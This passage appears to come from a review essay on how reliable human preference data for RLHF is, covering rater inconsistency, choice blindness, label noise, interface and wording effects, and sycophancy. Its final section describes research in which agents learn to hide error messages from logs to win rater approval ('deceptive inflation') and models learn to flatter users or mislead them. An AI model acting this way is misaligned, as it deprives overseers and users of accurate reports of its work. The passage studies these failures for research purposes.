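Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but these cases include only answers that changed, so they cannot show how common any category is among all answers. The labels also depend heavily on the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that a greeting gives nobody grounds for a preference, and all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were labelled non-attitudes. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their own reasoning. They concede that an extreme non-attitude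 and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside.

To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent from *PluriHarms* (2026). In that study, American raters scored the harmfulness of English prompts, not of a model's outputs, from 0 to 100. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

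Two of these pairs show the difference between random and systematic error. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding more raters would not remove that 15-point difference. Phrasing alone may have caused it, or raters may have seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

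### Dropping the inconsistent raters

PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of inconsistency for the dataset as a whole. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of equally large random samples of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random sample, which the researchers took as a sign of weak or missing preferences. Most raters had ratios below 1.

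The paper's main result is that dropping the high-ratio raters flips the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" on 18.6% of prompts. It also reports that mean ratings move by 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves of the raters, with the more consistent half scoring prompts as more harmful. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

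Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by five raters at a time. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, so a developer would change some verdicts by keeping either half alone.

A deeper problem is that a rater's scores can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. Suppose one rater gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 30 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater is drawing a sensible distinction, but will tend to get the higher ratio and the lower average. Distinctions like this could produce much of the link between inconsistency and leniency even if every rater has a preference. The result shows that the choice of raters affects which prompts count as harmful, but not that the dropped raters' answers were meaningless.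 Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether dropping them would produce a better reward model.

### A missing preference or a hard question

A rater whose answers vary may just have a weak preference. If the rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule assigns a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues think learning this gap is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they argue that the rule cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that vary with features a model should not learn, such as wording and order.

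The reply is more convincing about wording and order effects than about non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no opinion. If these raters choose at random, the rule treats the outputs as equally good, which is reasonable to learn from people who don't care. When their answers are mixed with those of raters who have a view, they add random error that shrinks the learned gap between outputs but doesn't reverse it. When raters respond to wording or order, however, the model learns a preference created by how the question was asked.

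A weak preference is hard to distinguish from no preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, even though they had once wanted these questions answered and so had as much reason as anyone to hold a preference.

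At least two accounts predict that figure. Everyone could have a leaning and follow it 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 36% of the answers could be firm and the other 64% random, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. A third round would not distinguish these accounts if leanings are evenly split between the two sides, because under both, people who switched once are equally likely to choose either side next. Converse's test can therefore separate random answers from lasting changes of mind, but not from weak leanings. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing in part that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

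If instability comes from hard questions, answers should be steadier on easy ones. In the retest, people repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those first called "slightly better", but with only 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could be chance. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a clearer contrast, from people who judged some moral scenarios many times. On scenarios designed to be uncontroversial, participants agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. On the controversial ones, some people always gave the same answer, while others gave the same answer only half the time. Only 5 of 52 people never changed their answer to any repeated scenario. People who can answer easy questions reliably are unlikely to be merely careless, though some may still have no view on the hard ones.

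*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should behave, already includes this kind of check. Every participant judges the same 20 scenarios again, and the more often their two answers match, the more weight their judgments get. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it gives full weight to someone who misreads the question the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version of the check would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job if 5% of the items are repeats.

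### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *PairPref* (2026), two people judged whether a user's stated preference applied in a given situation, and they agreed 99% of the time. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, people agree on the better answer 81 to 82% of the time, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). In that paper's own study, three experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their agreement score was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic's 63% for helpfulness, mentioned earlier, is near the bottom of this range.

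A low agreement rate can mean that raters disagree with one another or that each rater answers inconsistently. If all raters had the same leanings and followed them 80% of the time, two of them would agree on 68% of pairs, just as often as one rater would agree with their own earlier answers. A developer who sees 63% could therefore mistake inconsistent answers for a divided public, and has to ask the same people again to find out. The difference matters most if raters have, in Coyne's terms, the authority to decide, because the public's differing views should then count but random variation in answers should not.

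### Choices that raters fail to recognise

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Psychologists call this "choice blindness". In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same swap on raters of AI outputs and on language models.

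Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of outputs from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one output on a new page, labeled as their selection, and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per participant, the output shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant chose an output that explained why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected output, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

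The written reasons are less alarming than the 91%. In 42 of the 200 trials (21%), participants gave a reason that fitted only the swapped output. In 69 trials (34.5%), their reason fitted the output they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered what they liked without noticing that the text was different. Another 71 reasons were too vague to match to either output, along the lines of "Good response. I like it". Some participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so, since nine described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards even though they had never objected to one.

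Swaps were hard to catch because participants saw one unlabeled output and could not compare it with the other, whereas professional raters can often see both throughout. Some pairs may also have been very similar, since Wu required only a modest difference in wording. Participants' choices matched Anthropic's stored labels just 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close. The sample was also small, and eleven people made all 18 objections, so the 200 trials are not independent and the uncertainty is wider than Wu's interval of 86 to 94%.

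The 91% is not an error rate for training labels, because in real training nobody swaps the outputs and the developer stores the rater's original choice. The experiment does undermine the common safeguard of asking raters to explain their choices. Some people will explain a choice they never made, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the choice expressed a settled preference.

### Training a reward model on swapped labels

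Wu next tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. The training data was 160,800 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, with the "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped on a random share of them, from 10% to 50%. Wu trained two models on this data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured how often each model scored the chosen output higher, and by how much, on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

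Wu treats the average margin between chosen and rejected outputs as the strength of the reward signal. This margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy barely moved, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the weaker signal. In the smaller model, accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 2.5 points with 20%.

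The Bradley–Terry rule predicts something like this. If 95% of raters would choose A, swapping 16% of the labels lowers A's share to 81% and halves the implied reward gap, from 2.9 to 1.4. A still ranks higher, so accuracy is not simply failing as a measure. With 30% of labels swapped, though, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing, and with 50% swapped it fell to chance.

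Random errors still did some harm. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels. The correlation between its scores and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The model relied more on this superficial feature as the labels became less informative, so random errors by raters can produce a systematic error in the reward.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of what the model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. Training pushes on each pair in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of its label. That factor is 0.5 when the two outputs have equal scores and 0.12 when the right output is already 2 points ahead. But if the label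 on that clear pair is reversed, the factor becomes 0.88, which is higher than for any close pair. Wu's explanation therefore doesn't fully account for the result.

None of these experiments reproduces how real raters err. A rater who cannot decide between two close outputs will pick the better one about half the time, but Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs. Real raters would come close to that only if they shared a bias, such as choosing the longer output whenever quality is hard to judge. Real errors are also rarely as random as Wu's uniform swaps, so developers cannot infer from the 16% and 33% thresholds how much unreliability they can tolerate.

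Those thresholds can't be compared directly with the 20% from the retest, which on one reading is how often people go against their own leaning. The thresholds count only the errors Wu added, and Anthropic's labels already contained errors of that kind. Wu's human experiment doesn't show how many, because it measured whether people noticed a swap, not how often their first choice was wrong.

### Strain as a possible source of bias

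A rater's answers might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress come to favour outputs that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting output by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to that output's reward. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

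Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. They have no direct evidence that strain changes the choices of people who compare outputs. The most direct test would be to follow individual raters and check whether they favour validating outputs more as they see more distressing material, but only the companies and their contractors hold the necessary records. Outsiders can look for unusually comforting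 language in the outputs of finished models, but a company may have chosen that tone on purpose.

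## How the question, the interface and rater training change the answers

If people form some preferences while answering, the question, response options, display and instructions partly determine what a developer records. This effect is hard to measure on open-ended questions because nobody knows what the rater wanted beforehand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem with the driving game described earlier. They taught everyone the same rewards, then varied the display, the training or the question.

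### A game in which everyone knows the rewards

Participants drove a delivery van around a grid, with the same points for moves, coins and reaching the destination as in the earlier example. They lost an extra point for each move on brick, 1 point for a roadblock, and 50 points for hitting a sheep, which also ended the run. They first drove through practice maps that introduced one or two of these rules at a time, then judged pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on a quiz about the game, or who preferred a clip that ended with the van hitting a sheep to one that didn't.

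The aim was to make people's answers follow one of two rules, either partial return (the points collected during a clip) or regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available). In each experiment, a control group learned the same game without being steered toward either rule. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target rule scores as better. The last column compares how often the rewards learned from each group's answers led to near-optimal driving.

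| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Control group | Steered group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Display of the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
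| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

### Displaying the quantity

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's score beside it, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the two groups that saw a number to use it, but about three quarters of the answers in each group followed the number shown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer this only as a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the right number would already know the reward and wouldn't need raters.

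The improvement in the learned rewards is harder to interpret. Like Knox and colleagues, the researchers ran a second round of judgments on pairs chosen to help partial return. These pairs made up 46% of the data from people who saw scores and 21% of the control group's data. Some of the improvement under partial return may therefore come from the larger share of these pairs.

### Training people to follow a rule

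The second experiment tested training that a developer could use in practice, with ten people in each group. The steered groups learned to calculate partial return or regret and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them. The lessons also warned them against the other rule. For example, people learning partial return were told not to favour a van for the points it might score later. They then judged 50 new pairs with no numbers displayed.

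Training raised agreement with both rules to about 75%, but the trained groups also answered different questions from the control group. People trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and people trained on regret had to say which had the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of naming the quantity in the question.

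Although these answers fitted partial return better than the control group's, they produced a worse reward. This is probably because, as described earlier, too little can be learned with partial return from clips of equal length. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 pairs with computer-generated answers, in which one van reached the destination early, the learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often. A developer therefore has to choose informative comparisons as well as train raters.

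The researchers next tested whether training carries over to a different game. New participants took the same lessons in the delivery game, then learned and judged a spaceship game with different costs and prizes. The lessons on partial return carried over well, but the lessons on regret had no measurable effect on their answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant "very easy", people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They also rated their skill at the calculation lower (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is close to "very easy", so the calculation may instead have been too hard to do reliably. The control group also followed regret 73% of the time without any lessons, which left less room for improvement. The researchers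 suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

The regret-trained group's answers fitted the rule no better than the control group's, but they produced a better learned reward. The researchers judged the improvement from graphs, without a statistical test, and each group had only ten people, so it may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Developers can easily reword the question they ask raters, and the third experiment tested whether this changes the answers. Three groups of nine people took identical lessons and judged the same pairs of paths. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but asking about decision-making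 did not detectably move them towards regret.

The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. For example, entering a tunnel far from the destination is wise even if the van comes out somewhere worse. One group again answered the question about decision-making. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Neither question moved answers significantly towards its target. The second instead moved them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, so a developer who chose that wording because it sounded right would have encouraged the wrong rule.

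These wording effects are also less certain than the significance tests imply. The tests treated each answer as a separate observation, but each group's 400 to 500 answers came from nine or ten people, and one person's answers tend to be similar. In the experiment without tunnels, the researchers discarded 33 of 60 participants for failing the checks, so the results describe people who understood the game well. Many raters may not understand their task that well.

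### Fitting people to the algorithm

These interventions fit people to the algorithm, and one could object that a developer should fit the algorithm to people instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the reward alone and change only how people turn it into an answer. This defence is reasonable in the game, because someone who wants the van to arrive cheaply can say which van has earned more so far, or which driver made better decisions, without wanting anything different. "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because each person has to guess which of these the researcher means.

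The researchers also considered whether their training had just taught people the game's rewards better. They argue that if it had, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best, and no group's did. But the answers of people trained on regret also fitted partial return somewhat better than the control group's did, and only 1 of 11 failed the checks, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group. Some of the effect may therefore come from understanding the game better.

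Outside the game, nobody can directly check whether the reward stayed the same. If a rater comparing two replies to a grieving user changes preference after training, the rater may have learned to express an existing view more accurately or may have adopted the trainer's view. If the rater had no settled view beforehand, there was no reward to preserve.

A developer could still ask raters whether they agree with the rule they were taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 among people taught regret and 4.2 among people taught partial return, so the partial-return group often applied a rule it did not fully accept. A score of 4.2 would give a developer reason to doubt that the answers expressed what raters wanted. A high score would be less informative,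 because the training itself may have produced the agreement.

Another check would be to ask people without this training to compare the finished systems. But experiments with language models show that the result also depends on how the developer asks.

### Scores and pairwise choices

Developers can ask raters to score each output separately or to pick the better of two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared these formats on 500 pairs of outputs from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers scored the outputs from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better output in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices, so a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s tie.

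The two formats gave different results on about 60% of pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Some of this disagreement would probably have appeared without any change of format, because different people gave the scores and the choices. When Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, they counted a tie against a winner as half a match and found 62.7% agreement. Counted the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%. The comparison isn't exact, since pooled answers should agree with each other more often than one person agrees with a group, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement between raters explains much of the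 60%. A cleaner experiment would have the same people use both formats and repeat one of them.

The rating format may still change which qualities people notice. In one example, workers who chose between two outputs preferred the dense answer and found the other dull, while workers who scored each output separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which dense answers get higher scores and accurate answers win direct comparisons, so the examples don't establish which format favours which quality.

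The format also affected which finished system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. They collected both kinds of label from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels cost too much. Alpaca generated 64 outputs for each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the output it scored highest. People then judged these selections against answers from an older OpenAI model.

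When people chose between answers, Alpaca without selection won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the choice-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 5 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 points with the choice-trained model. The clear advantage of training on choices disappeared, so a developer who tested only with choices would have been much more confident in training on choices than one who tested only with scores.

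### Question order and screen layout

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can alter the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to these changes than factual questions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes in layout also affect models trained on people's answers.

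In one study, 917 Americans labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then used one of five randomly assigned layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
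| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. People labelled less of a batch as offensive if they had already labelled the whole batch for hate speech, perhaps because they were tired.

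The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each model on new tweets. For offensive language, the four models trained on separate-screen labels had agreement scores of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the single-screen model. Layout therefore affected what the models learned, though accuracy differed by only about three percentage points.

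Nobody can say which layout is most accurate, because there is no agreed standard for labelling hate speech. The layout effects are errors if there is a correct label. But if every layout's labels are equally valid, a developer who chooses a layout is also choosing a definition of hate speech, probably without realising it.

Asking raters to compare two outputs would remove some of these effects. A layout that makes people more willing to call every tweet offensive may not change which of two tweets they find worse. But one output has to come first, and that order may also affect the answers.

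### Discretion in applying written principles

Even if a developer gives raters written principles to limit these effects, principles conflict, and raters have to decide which one matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion". Suppose a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. Of two raters applying the same list, one who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that lists serious possible causes, while one who puts reducing anxiety first may prefer a reply that recommends rest.

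Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also must weigh principles against each other. A judge's decision builds on earlier cases, and others can review and correct it. Raters usually give no reasons for their choices, and a model trained on those choices can repeat them across millions of conversations before anyone reviews them.

To study this discretion, Buyl and colleagues took pairs of outputs from two publicly available safety datasets and asked which output each principle favoured. When principles favoured different outputs, the rater's choice showed which principle took priority. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that if raters repeatedly favour "be helpful" over another principle, helpfulness has the higher priority in practice, whatever the official list implies. Buyl and colleagues found that these priorities differed between datasets, and that raters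 had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

"Arbitrarily" may be too harsh a word for the Anthropic dataset, because its workers mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A rater's choice may conflict with a researcher's list of principles but still follow a consistent principle of the rater's own.

Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on raters' choices could closely match the raters' priorities, but that RLHF did not reliably pass those priorities on to the language model. A developer who wants a particular order of priorities therefore has to state it to raters and then check whether the finished model follows it.

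### Knowing that an answer will train a system

People may also answer differently because they know a system will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

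In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI system and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI system they would face in a later session. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 people in the control group did. The two groups treated fairer offers about the same.

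Participants training the system might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment added a group whose responses would train a system that only other people would face. This group of 107 rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to face the system themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group of 101. Based on the reported statistics, the gap between the training groups and the control group was about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second.

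Treiman and colleagues paid participants 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and feeling watched may have made them act more fairly. The researchers never explained how the system would learn, so participants had to guess what effect a rejection would have.

A later paper suggests that the change can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who had trained the system kept rejecting more unfair offers in a second session, even after the researchers told them their answers would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour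 had become a habit, but people may instead have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool also examined whether people make these choices strategically. They told some participants that their responses would teach an AI system how to respond to offers that the participants or others would make later. People could earn more by accepting low offers, which paid them immediately and would also teach the system to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than calculation, though someone who cares about fairness could also reject an unfair offer after careful thought.

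Nobody has shown that raters of chatbot outputs change their answers in the same way. Unlike these players, they usually give up no money by choosing one output over another. But they know they are training a system, so they may choose the output they think an AI system should give people, even if they would rather receive the other one themselves. That choice is a systematic error if the developer wants evidence of what users like, but it may be what the developer needs if raters have, in Coyne's terms, the authority to decide how the system should behave.

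## What happens when a model is trained to please its raters

The experiments described so far kept the outputs fixed and varied the rater, the question or the screen. In training, the outputs shift towards whatever raters are likely to approve. Raters may approve an output because it is good or because they miss its flaws, and training reinforces the output either way.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

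In a hypothetical example, half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 90% of those. They also accept 5% of the plainly wrong answers and 30% of the convincing wrong ones. If training makes far more of the wrong answers convincing and changes nothing else, raters will accept more of the model's answers even though it is no more accurate.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
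| Right answers | 50% | 50% |
| Convincing share of wrong answers | 10% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5% | 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% |
| Approval | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 7.5% = 49% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 25% = 57.5% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 8% | 22% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, more than triples here, although the raters judge each kind of answer exactly as well as before. A developer who tracked only approval would see a gain of almost 9 points and conclude that the model had improved. Testing the raters on outputs from before training would not reveal the problem either, because the false positive rate on those outputs would still be 7.5%.

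By the same numbers, correcting a plainly wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance from 5% to 90%, while making it convincing but still wrong raises the chance only to 30%. This suggests that training favours accuracy wherever the model can become more accurate, but that a model without the knowledge or information to be right can gain approval only by sounding right.

### Raters who see only part of the work

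Raters miss faults for many reasons, including lack of time or expertise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a simpler one, that the rater cannot see everything the system did. For example, when a chatbot searches the web, the user sees the answer but not the pages the chatbot read.

In their model, the rater looks at the visible part of the work, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to pick the option with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard training ignores this step and learns the apparent reward instead of the actual one. For each piece of work, the rater may overestimate or underestimate the actual reward. On average, across everything a system does:

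apparent reward − actual reward = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training finds the system with the highest apparent reward, but a different system has the highest actual reward. The trained system looks better than the truly best one and is worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual reward is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the rater must overestimate the trained system more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues conclude that the system must either make its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or sacrifice actual reward to show the rater how good its work is, which they call overjustification, or do both. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

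In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs two software packages and the rater reads the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater prefers this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log. A suspicious rater assumes that no message means the agent skipped the package, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Telling raters to be more suspicious could therefore replace hidden errors with overlong logs.

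The equation also applies to raters who only accept or reject answers. Overestimation is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which rises from 3.75% to 12.5% in the invented example. Underestimation is the share that are right but rejected, which stays at 5%.

A developer could try to correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard training failed to find the best behaviour. Training that used an exact model of what the rater saw and believed succeeded in three of them, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could show which the rater would prefer. Real developers also don't know exactly what their raters believe.

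Lang and colleagues consider their model optimistic because it assumes that raters reason consistently about what they cannot see. It may be pessimistic in one respect, because the simulated raters never learn how the agent behaves. A real rater who caught an agent hiding errors would probably stop trusting clean logs.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) made it the standard example of a fault that raters reward. The paper reported that five AI assistants were sycophantic, and that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. However, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) points out that the earlier paper's study with people used a model explicitly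 instructed to deceive them. That study therefore showed that such answers can fool people, but not that ordinary training produces them.

More recent work finds that raters' preference for agreement is usually small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices. They used a language model to grade each output on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

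| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred output agreed more | Equal | Preferred output agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this agreement was appropriate. When users made a valid factual claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable output was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. When users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly favoured the less agreeable output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally prefer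 flattery. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

A small preference can also grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this happens for an idealised form of RLHF, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(training strength × reward)

Under this formula, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average value of the exponential term than correcting answers. This means a higher average reward when training is weak. When training is strong, the highest-scoring answers largely determine this average, so a few agreeing answers that score exceptionally well can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers usually score better.

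In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable of two outputs 59% of the time when the outputs differed in agreeableness, which implies a reward gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley–Terry rule. As a rough illustration, suppose the same gap applied when users were mistaken, nothing else affected the reward, and the model initially agreed with 20% of mistaken users. That share would rise to 26% at a training strength of 1, 60% at 5 and 90% at 10. In practice, a reward for accuracy would counteract this increase. A model that was confident of the facts would also have little sycophancy to amplify. If it initially agreed with only 0.1% of mistaken users, it would agree with only 0.6% at a training strength of 5.

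Raters are not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even before this training, the models shifted towards a wrong answer when someone in the prompt claimed it was right, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable person. But they largely kept their answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its original did. This suggests that the later training made the models more likely to give in, but that training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not establish how much of the change came from raters' choices.

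### An experiment on people judging wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

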